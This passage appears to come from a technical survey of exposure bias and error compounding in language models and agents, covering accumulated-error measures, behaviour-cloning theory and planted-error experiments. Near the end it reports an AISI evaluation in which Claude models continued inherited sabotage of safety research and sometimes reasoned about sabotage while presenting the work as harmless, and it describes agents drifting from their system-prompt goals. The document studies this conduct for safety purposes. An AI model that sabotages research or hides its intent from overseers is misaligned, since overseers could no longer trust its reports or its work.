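Arora and colleagues applied this analysis to language models. The expert becomes an oracle $o$, a model whose probabilities count as correct. Since the oracle chooses words at random, counting differing words would be unfair, and they used a log ratio as the loss after each prefix:

$$\ell(h)=\sum_{w} o(w\mid h)\,\log\frac{o(w\mid h)}{p_\theta(w\mid h)}.$$

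This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities, which teacher forcing minimizes on the oracle's prefixes.

They then averaged this loss over two sets of prefixes. Up to length $l$, the average error on the oracle's prefixes and the regret on the model's own are

$$\epsilon_{\le l}=\frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_{\mathrm{ref}}^t}[\ell(h)],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\le l}=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim d_{\pi}^t}[\ell(h)].$$

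From these they defined two measures:

$$\text{AccErr}_{\le}(l)=\frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}},\qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}_{\le}(l)=\frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l}-l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}\times100.$$

AccErr (accumulated error) is the total error divided by the average teacher-forced error. It equals $l$ if the model does equally well on both kinds of prefix and grows faster than $l$ if errors build up. %ExAccErr (excess accumulated error) is the percentage by which AccErr exceeds $l$.

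In He and colleagues' two-word language, the flawed model starts with A too often and predicts badly after it. Its loss is 0.74 bits at the first word, 0.74 bits after A and zero after B. On the oracle's prefixes, A comes first half the time, so the total loss is 0.74 + 0.37 = 1.11 bits. On the model's own prefixes, A comes first 90% of the time, so the total is 0.74 + 0.66 = 1.40 bits, and %ExAccErr is 27%. EB-C for the same model was 1.8, an 80% difference. The EB-C difference is larger because it covers only the second word, while %ExAccErr also includes the first word's loss, which is the same in both totals because no prefix comes before it.

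### What Arora and colleagues found

The model under test was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The oracle was a GPT-2 model that Arora and colleagues had fine-tuned on Wikitext-103, the same Wikipedia collection that He and colleagues used. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from its training portion and let the model continue each one to a maximum length of 512. They repeated this with several decoding methods, which are ways of choosing words from the model's probabilities:

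| Decoding method | %ExAccErr | Repetition of 4-token sequences | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.899 | 7,833 |
| Beam search (5 beams) | 69.72% | 0.809 | 10,966 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.37% | 0.188 | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.156 | 25,225 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 100) | 35.37% | 0.169 | 26,251 |
| Top-p sampling (p = 0.94) | 48.71% | 0.222 | 22,582 |
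| Human text | – | 0.027 | 28,739 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, and beam search looks for a probable sequence by keeping several candidates. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature flattens them. Top-p sampling is like top-k sampling, but it keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to p. The excess for greedy decoding is over 70% in a figure caption in the same paper, but 60.96% in the table.

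The decoding method affects this measure only through the prefixes it produces. After each prefix, the comparison uses the model's full probabilities, whichever word the method would pick. The teacher-forced error is therefore the same for every method, and Arora and colleagues argue that this rules out model quality as the reason for the differences. The methods with more excess error also tended to produce worse text. With greedy decoding, one continuation repeated the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over.

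That is good evidence that how a model chooses words affects how far it drifts, but weaker evidence about teacher forcing, which trains a model to match real text when it samples at temperature 1. The 39.37% figure is therefore the relevant one for judging the training method. Greedy decoding adds another 22 points, but teacher forcing does not train the model for that way of choosing words. The text with the lowest figure, at temperature 1.2, has General Grant arrested "at the Battle of Camp Amish", so a low score is not evidence that the text is true.

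Arora and colleagues describe the growth of AccErr as near-quadratic, but their percentages suggest slower growth. AccErr is the length $l$ times one plus the excess. If the excess rose in a straight line from zero to 61% over the full length, doubling the length from half to full would multiply AccErr by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. Errors did accumulate, but at 512 tokens the total was about 1.6 times the no-accumulation value, far below the theoretical maximum of 512 times.

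They also compared these quantities with log perplexity, the standard teacher-forced score for a language model. Its correlation with the average per-step error was 0.9997, which is mostly expected because the two differ only by a constant. Its correlation with regret divided by length was only 0.4003. This shows that a teacher-forced score can miss most of the change in free-running error as a text gets longer, and a teacher-forced violation rate could miss it too. The result doesn't show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly, because each point in the comparison is a text length, not a model.

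### Why the result differs from He and colleagues'

He et al. also sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities in their main experiments, and found differences of less than 3%. Some of the disagreement is due to length, because they stopped at 100 tokens. An excess that grows linearly to 39% over 512 tokens would be only about 8% at 100.

The choice of models may explain more. He et al. trained their tested model on text generated by the model they used as ground truth. Arora et al. apparently tested GPT-2 as released, but their oracle was fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Released GPT-2 learned from general web pages, so its continuation of an encyclopedia article can turn into something like a blog post. It then predicts the next word of a blog post, while the oracle still favors encyclopedic text. The log ratio counts this disagreement as an error even if the blog post is good. Some of the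 39% could therefore be a drift in style between two models with different training rather than accumulated mistakes.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Arora and colleagues place the regret between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With the log-ratio loss, neither limit is guaranteed.

The upper limit assumes costs between 0 and 1, but a log ratio has no upper bound. Take $T=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ again, and suppose the model opens 10% of its texts with a word the oracle never uses. On the oracle's prefixes, this adds about 0.105 nats, which is within the total of 0.2. Now suppose that after this word the oracle is certain of the next one, and the model gives that next word a probability of $10^{-20}$. The log ratio there is about 46, and 10% of the model's texts reach this position, so it adds 4.6 to the regret and the total exceeds the limit of 4.

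The theorem also requires the loss to be at least as large as the chance that the two policies act differently, which Arora and colleagues state as an assumption. The log ratio can fail this condition. For example, two identical models that each pick at random from a thousand words have a log ratio of zero but will nearly always pick different words.

The lower limit fails whenever a model does better on its own text than on the expert's. If the two-word model started with A only 10% of the time, its regret would be 0.74 + 0.07 = 0.81 bits, below the supposed minimum of 1.11, and %ExAccErr would be −27%. The agent that asks a question before deleting anything is a similar case. A negative value is valid, so a tester should not round it up to zero.

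A harder problem, which also affects EB-C, is that the oracle has to predict correctly what should follow strange prefixes. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia gives a model no special knowledge of what should follow a sentence repeated six times. In *MiniLLM* (2023), a paper about training small models to imitate large ones, Gu, Dong and colleagues noticed that the small model sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the large one scored highly. If the model and the oracle both expect a loop to continue, the log ratio is small, so the repeated text counts as nearly error-free.

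%ExAccErr nevertheless fits best in distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher's probabilities are the target by definition, so there is no need to assume that they match the true distribution of language. Gu and colleagues report lower exposure bias for a student trained on its own outputs than for students trained by the usual methods. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to models that handle images as well as text. It treats a value near zero as a sign that exposure bias is under control, and found that some bias remained. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) uses synthetic data with a known oracle instead of natural text, and measures the excess at a length of 15 tokens, where errors began to amplify. These results show how far a student drifts from its teacher, but not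 whether the drift is harmful, since a student could become safer by departing from an unsafe teacher.

### When copying avoids quadratic growth

*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) cites Arora and colleagues for the view that students trained on a teacher's fixed outputs inherently suffer from exposure bias. Later theory suggests that the harm depends on conditions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the observation that an average per-step error doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. Suppose again that $\epsilon$ is 1% over 20 steps. If the mistakes are scattered, about 18% of runs contain one. But if the learner is wrong at every step on 1% of tasks and perfect on the rest, only 1% of runs go wrong, and the regret is at most 0.2. The bound of 4 holds in both cases but is far too pessimistic in the second.

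They therefore look at whole runs. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's. This is because a run without any departure consists of the expert's actions and the environment's responses to them, so it is equally likely whether the learner or the expert is acting. A teacher-forced test can measure this chance exactly if the tester scores each recorded run as a whole. But for a language-model agent the result may be useless, because almost every run departs from the operator's actions somewhere and most departures are harmless.

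The usual training loss, which adds up log probabilities over a run, also works on whole runs. Foster and colleagues used this to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is a reward, $R$ is the largest possible total reward for a run, $n$ is the number of expert runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length of the run does not appear in the bound. If each step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals the length and the bound grows linearly with it. If only the outcome of the run counts, as with an episode violation rate, $R$ is 1 and longer runs do not change the bound.

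This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes a measured per-step error as given. The new one concerns how well training controls errors over whole runs, and it has conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly.
- It must use the same weights at every step, as transformers do. With separate weights for each step, quadratic growth can return.
- The expert must act deterministically. If the expert makes random choices and every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of their length, even if the learner can query the expert as in DAgger.

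Under the first two conditions, DAgger cannot improve on copying's dependence on run length for every set of policies, but it can help in particular cases. In an example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, and the second easily corrects a mistake in the first. A learner that only sees expert runs needs a great many of them to copy the first action, whereas one that can ask the expert for help learns the correction instead. Similarly, an agent that can't learn an operator's complicated opening steps might learn how to recover from poor ones if someone shows it.

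Foster and colleagues tested the theory by giving learners the same network design as their experts. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, longer runs did not noticeably increase regret, and in the game they reduced it. In a bracket-closing task with a small GPT-2-style transformer, regret did rise with length. They attribute this to longer tasks needing a more complex expert, and the expert's weights did grow. This is plausible, but weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity.

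The requirement that the learner can represent the expert is hard to meet when a small model copies a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it is not met. Even if some available model is close to the expert over whole runs, ordinary training can choose one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the run's length. Neither changing the loss at each token nor using the per-step objectives of online methods can remove this factor. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

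*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some experimental support, using tasks in which the learner sees only part of the situation. Regret depended strongly on run length for plain copying and more weakly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had seen little such dependence when the learner could represent the expert, so the newer result suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of examples.

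Errors can grow faster in robotics. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which errors can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps. These results concern continuous movements, where a learner is always slightly off and the physics can magnify the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as less severe when states and actions are discrete, as they are for text and tool calls.

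Rewritten demonstrations may create a mismatch of their own. Rohatgi and colleagues list privileged information, which the expert acts on but the learner can't see, as one source of trouble in robotics. An editor who rewrites an unsafe run knows how it ended, and may have the agent open the one folder that holds the family photographs and skip nine others that look the same in the listing. Nothing in the history justifies that choice, so the agent can't learn it however many rewritten runs it trains on, and it may open the wrong folder on a new disk.

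## Testing models on histories that contain mistakes

Reference histories and an agent's own histories differ in more than their mistakes, so a gap between its scores on the two does not show that mistakes caused it. A controlled test keeps the task and the step the same and changes only how faulty the history is. He et al. did something like this by shuffling prefixes, and their small models largely recovered. In later experiments, researchers planted mistakes that looked like the model's own, and many models did not recover.

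### A running sum with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task in which each step is very easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt.

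A turn counts as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 57, the history says 60, and the next word is worth −64. The correct answer is then −4, although the true total is now −7. Without this rule, a single mistake would make every later answer count as wrong, even if the model never made another.

Sinha and colleagues first let the models run normally and answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models, which have 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant error rate of 5% per turn could explain this, since it would leave only 46% of runs clean after 15 turns. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

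Accuracy could fall over many turns because the input gets longer or because it fills up with the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any fall since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors caused the additional fall, because the length is the same.

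Both effects appeared. Larger models were less affected by length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. These three models would have scored almost perfectly on a teacher-forced test that used only correct histories, and the test would not have revealed this decline.

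Sinha and colleagues called this self-conditioning and suggested that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong answers gives the model examples of answering wrongly, and larger models are better at continuing a pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

The experimenters wrote the planted errors themselves and presented them as the model's earlier answers. A model that is nearly always right would rarely produce a history in which half the answers are wrong, so its lower accuracy on such histories is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary runs.

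### Attempts to remove the effect

Thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer, and are usually trained to do so with reinforcement learning. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offered two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward solving the task. Or the models may benefit because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they think about each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The user's messages still list every word, so a model can ignore those answers and recompute the total, but an agent that has deleted a folder can't start again in this way.

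Written reasoning did not help when it stayed in the history. Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, but the models stopped doing so if their earlier reasoning was removed, so it had to be kept. The researchers wrote a program to generate that earlier reasoning, including errors, and accuracy still fell as the errors increased. They warned that this version of the experiment is hard to control because a faulty chain of reasoning can go wrong in several places. But many agents keep their earlier reasoning in the history, so the good result for Qwen3 may not apply to them.

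Another approach is to shorten the visible history. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This works because each new total depends only on the last total and the new word. In the disk-space task, an agent that saw only recent turns could lose the user's answer about which folders to keep.

The researchers also prompted models to check the previous total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it had without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They produced too much reasoning during the checks and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes.

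A single error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a long list of records to process one at a time. Each answer began with the number of records so far. Without any edits, the model never got this number wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's answers, at about step 100, to make the number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still 10 too high.

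When a reminder of the true number came before every later message, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version of the task, which put irrelevant text before every message. Serval gave the reminder after the model's first counting error. In 8 of the 15 runs he could assess, the model then counted correctly for at least five steps, but in 4 of those 8 it later went wrong again.

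Serval's model made no mistakes after the edit under the scoring rule for the running sum, because it added one each time, but every answer was wrong compared with the true count. Serval also points out that the model's instructions were to carry the previous number forward, so it was arguably following them when it continued from the wrong one. An experiment that plants errors therefore has to separate a planted error that persists from the new errors it causes, because only the new errors are self-conditioning.

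### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

The result for Qwen3 thinking models does not mean that reasoning protects a model from every kind of mistake in its input. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem, told them to check each attempt, and asked for a new solution. They chose mathematics, science, code and puzzle problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time, and took the failed attempts from those models.

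These are some of the results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME), with 16 answers per problem:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are small and could partly be noise, since there were so few problems. On another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better with one wrong draft than with none. But Qwen3-32B lost over 20 points, although wrong totals had not affected Qwen3 thinking models. This may be because a model can recalculate a total without looking at its old answers, whereas these models were told to read a failed attempt at the same problem they had to solve.

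The table compares inputs that include a wrong draft with inputs that include no draft, so the inputs also differ in length. Length is probably not the main cause of the difference in performance, because correct drafts generally improved it.

Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the models were told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the Game of 24, where a player has to combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, so they measured the distance between two solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. New solutions were closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without it, which suggests that the models kept some of the draft's structure even though they had rejected its answer. An agent might similarly admit that a plan failed and then try a slightly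 different version of it.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for the first error in their own reasoning, cut the text there and tried again. They were two to four times as accurate when the part they kept was free of errors. This comparison does not control for problem difficulty. A model may be more likely to find its error on problems that are easier for it, and it would also do better on those problems at the second attempt.

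### Taking over a run that has gone off course

The running-sum paper's evidence on agents is much weaker than the evidence from its main experiment. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated how often the agent seemed to get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. Their estimates were 48% of failures for ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% for WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% for GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

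Nobody changed the histories in these runs, so the cause is uncertain. An agent may repeat a bad search because the earlier searches misled it, or because it can't generate a better one. The percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, controlled what agents inherited. In their simulated hedge fund, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions. Every quarter, the agent receives a budget, a list of stocks and accurate forecasts, along with news and messages from stakeholders urging it to care about the environment. The profitable stocks are not the low-emission ones, so the agent has to choose between profit and lower emissions.

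Goal drift means moving away from the goal in the system prompt. Menon and colleagues measured it by comparing the money in stocks that fit the goal, $S_t$, with the money in stocks that do not, $M_t$. With $B_t$ for the total budget at step $t$, drift is

$$GD_t=\frac12\left(1-\frac{S_t-M_t}{B_t}\right).$$ If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks. With $75 million in profitable stocks and $25 million in low-emission ones, drift is 0.25.

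When each model worked alone for 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal. The newer models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking) stayed on goal apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then took one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had each newer model take over after step 30 and continue for 10 steps. They repeated this with 10 random seeds, which changed the available stocks and the messages.

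After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and usually increased it. Thinking helped, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking still had trouble returning to the profit goal, even though they typically recognized it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Results for most models varied a lot between seeds.

Part of the measured drift comes from the inherited portfolio rather than the text. Suppose a model takes over 30 equal budgets' worth of low-emission stocks, invests the next 10 budgets perfectly and sells nothing. Drift falls only from 1 to 0.75. In another version of the test, Menon and colleagues saw several models put new money into profitable stocks but keep the old ones. The researchers count this as drift because the system prompt told the agents to reinvest existing holdings too. When they removed that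 sentence from the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer stayed fully on goal after a takeover. Old holdings cannot explain why drift rose for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because drift can rise only if the agent buys more of the wrong stocks or sells the right ones.

In the other version, the agent had to minimize emissions until the fund reached a target and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the 32-step emissions phase and the next 10 steps, and then the newer models took over. Most of them had low drift when they did the whole task themselves, but after the takeover only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced drift to zero within 10 steps. With a 16-step emissions phase, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also did, so a longer bad history may be harder to recover from.

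All these models were continuing someone else's work. Menon and colleagues tested models on their own messages instead. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to demand low emissions without announcing the change. The model's earlier actions had been correct when it took them, but they were now examples of pursuing the wrong goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit for the next 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched too, and in one run it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

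A simpler test would not have predicted these results. Menon and colleagues also put the profit goal in the system prompt and had the user immediately ask for low emissions, with no earlier history. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the worst after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user in this test, but they had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt changed.

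The takeover results also depend on the environment. In a simulated emergency room, the agent has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and it drifts if it treats the sickest patients first. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under the same kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues measured loyalty to the system prompt, not safety, so an agent that drifts here might be behaving better than one that does not.

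The takeover test in the trading simulation used a single drifting run, so the 10 seeds show how continuations of one bad history vary, not how models respond to bad histories in general. The test also differs from a model working alone in who wrote the history and what the portfolio contains, as well as in the mistakes.

### Histories that disagree with the environment

In the running sum, correcting a wrong answer in the history removes the error completely. But an agent's mistakes can also alter files or databases, and editing the history doesn't undo those changes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects newer models. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the environment, and changed either the history or the environment before another model continued.

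In one experiment, the agent fills a grid, for example a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. Pakhomov and colleagues collected 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each state with four versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually three and often including the wrong one, that were right at the end:

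| History, with the wrong value still in the grid | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note giving the right value and naming the error | 66% |

The edited history contains the correct value, but the models did worse with it than with the original. This may be because models treat a completed entry as a sign that the square needs no more work, or because they give more weight to a note from the user than to an old action of their own. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the note and the edit differ in too many ways. Most continuations used all 24 of their steps, so some models might have fixed the remaining squares if they had been given more.

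The other experiment varied the environment as well. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, just after they had changed some data. The change either stayed in the database or was undone, and the history said either that it had succeeded or that it had failed. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed:

| History | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
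|---|---|---|
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |

The models did better with the true report in both cases. For six of the eight models, the environment changed the benefit of a success report in the same direction, and this effect met the researchers' strict significance threshold.

These results matter for anyone who makes test histories by editing text. Suppose a tester takes a run in which the agent deleted a folder of photographs and rewrites the deletion as a harmless listing of the folder, but doesn't restore the files. The history now contains no deletion, but the photographs are still missing from the disk. The agent's next actions may be a response to this contradiction and may not show what it would do after a run that was actually safe. To avoid this, the tester has to change the environment to match the edited history or replay the edited actions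 from the beginning.

### How often the bad history occurs

Planted errors and takeovers measure how much worse a model acts after a bad history. They do not measure how often it produces one. Let $q$ be the share of the agent's own runs that have a faulty history at a given step, $a$ the violation rate after sound histories and $b$ the violation rate after faulty ones. If all the reference histories are sound, and the agent's own sound histories are otherwise like them, the safety gap at that step is

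$$(1-q)\,a+q\,b-a=q\,(b-a).$$

In the disk-space example, the faulty history is the bare listing, which leads to a bad deletion 40% of the time instead of 1%. A tester who inserted it would find a difference of 39 percentage points. The agent opens with the bare listing in 10% of its runs, so the gap is 3.9 points. If it did so once in 10,000 runs, the tester would still find a difference of 39 points, but the gap would be about 0.004 points.

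The newer models in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation hardly ever drifted when they worked alone, so $q$ was close to zero for them there, even though some of them did badly after a takeover. Other environments produce faulty histories much more often. Pakhomov and colleagues did not set out to measure how often this happens, but they counted the runs from which they took their grid states. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that the history recorded as successfully entered. In AppWorld, all 72 changes that the history recorded as successful were in the database.

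The kind of mistake also matters. The step violation rate in free running counts only runs with no earlier violation, so the only earlier mistakes that can affect it are ones that broke no rule, such as the bare listing. If an agent becomes more dangerous only after its first violation, the episode violation rate does not change. Suppose the chance of a violation is 1% per step until the first one and 5% per step afterwards. Over 20 steps, 18.2% of runs contain a violation, the same as if the chance had stayed at 1%, but the average number of violations per run rises from 0.20 to 0.27.

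Some safety tests start from a history that already contains a violation, to find out whether a model stops or carries on. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with four Claude models acting as researchers inside an AI company. Another model first generated realistic runs in which an agent begins to sabotage safety research, with the intent visible in both its reasoning and its actions. AISI cut these runs at various points and had each Claude model continue them. It also had the models do research tasks from the beginning, with no sabotage in the history.

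None of the four models sabotaged the research when they started from the beginning. When they inherited a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. In the full report of the same name, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that the models showed little sign of recognizing that they had not written the earlier steps.

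UK AISI treats the continuation results as less direct evidence because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. If a model never starts sabotage itself, its 7% continuation rate adds nothing to the violation rate of its own runs. But the tests covered 297 scenarios, and even 297 independent runs with no sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. All four models could also distinguish the test scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to, so they may have behaved better than usual in the tests.

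The 7% matters more when one model takes over another's work, because $q$ then depends on the model that came before. AISI gives this as one reason for running the test. It also says that a model willing to continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in an untested situation, but that the relationship is still unclear.

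## Does exposure bias matter for large language models?

Researchers disagree about exposure bias partly because they are answering different questions:

- Does a model do worse after its own text than after reference text?
- Does the difference grow as the text gets longer?
- Does training on the model's own outputs remove it?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) separated a general loss of quality from a loss that grows during generation. They did this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, an earlier version of their paper on self-recovery.

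### What the training objective guarantees

The sceptics' theoretical argument comes from He and colleagues, who argue that teacher forcing already minimizes the divergence between real texts and the model's own. The strength of this guarantee depends on how close training gets to the minimum.

Let $K$ be the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,P_\theta)$ for whole texts, and let $A$ be a fault that never occurs in real text. Sorting texts into faulty and fault-free ones can only reduce the divergence between the two distributions. After sorting, it is $-\ln(1-P_\theta(A))$, so

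$$P_\theta(A)\le 1-e^{-K}.$$

This limits how often the fault appears in free-running text, even though $K$ only sums errors on reference prefixes. If the model's average error is 0.0001 nats per token, a 500-token text has $K=0.05$, and at most 4.9% of the model's texts can contain the fault. At 0.001 nats per token the limit is 39%, and at 0.01 it is 99%. The sceptics are therefore right about a nearly perfect model, but a model with a small error per token could still produce the fault in most long texts.

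In He and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the tested model had a perplexity of 84 and the reference model had 24. That is a difference of about 1.25 nats per token, so the guarantee would be almost useless after only a few tokens. The tested model still did nearly as well on its own prefixes as on reference ones. It must have generalized well to its own prefixes, which the training objective does not ensure.

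*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) makes the dependence on generalization explicit. It proves an upper bound on a student model's exposure bias based on errors on the teacher's prefixes. One condition is a fixed limit on how many times as likely any prefix can be under the student, or under any mixture of student and teacher, as under the teacher. No such limit exists if the student produces a prefix that the teacher never does. In the disk-space task, this would happen with the bare listing if an editor had removed it from every demonstration.

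Sceptics also point to what large models can do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites outputs that stay coherent over several pages and models that correct themselves partway through. Shen and colleagues, however, claim that a model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning ends in "total logical collapse" once it drifts. Long, coherent outputs count against such a strong claim, but they are weaker evidence about teacher forcing itself, because developers often follow teacher-forced training with reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

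### LeCun's compounding argument

The best-known argument against autoregressive language models comes from Yann LeCun of New York University and, at the time, Meta. He wrote in slides for a July 2023 talk that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (LeCun, 2023). He supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the answer can never return to that set, the probability that $n$ tokens are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on the talk, gives this formula. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

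The formula also shows how long a run can be before it becomes unreliable. Write $p=1-e$ for the accuracy at each step and $s$ for the share of runs that are still free of errors. Setting $p^H=s$ and solving for the number of steps gives

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a tenth of all runs have failed by about step 10 and half by about step 69, since $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99\approx 69$. At 99.9%, half have failed by about step 693, so a small improvement per step allows much longer runs.

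A constant $e$ means the model is as accurate after its own text as after reference text. LeCun's formula therefore describes a model that has no exposure bias but still fails on long outputs. An agent with a constant step violation rate of 1% would break a rule in half of its runs by step 69, even though its safety gap would be zero at every step. A success rate that falls with length is evidence of exposure bias only if it falls faster than the error rates on reference prefixes predict.

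*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes between failing to carry out a plan during generation, which compounding errors can cause, and failing to learn the plan in the first place. The usual defence of next-token prediction, that any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, shows only what a powerful enough model could express.

### Which assumptions fail

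LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two more: the error rate is the same at every position, and errors are unrecoverable. Each assumption can fail, but not always in the model's favour. These are calculated examples, all with an error rate that starts at 1%:

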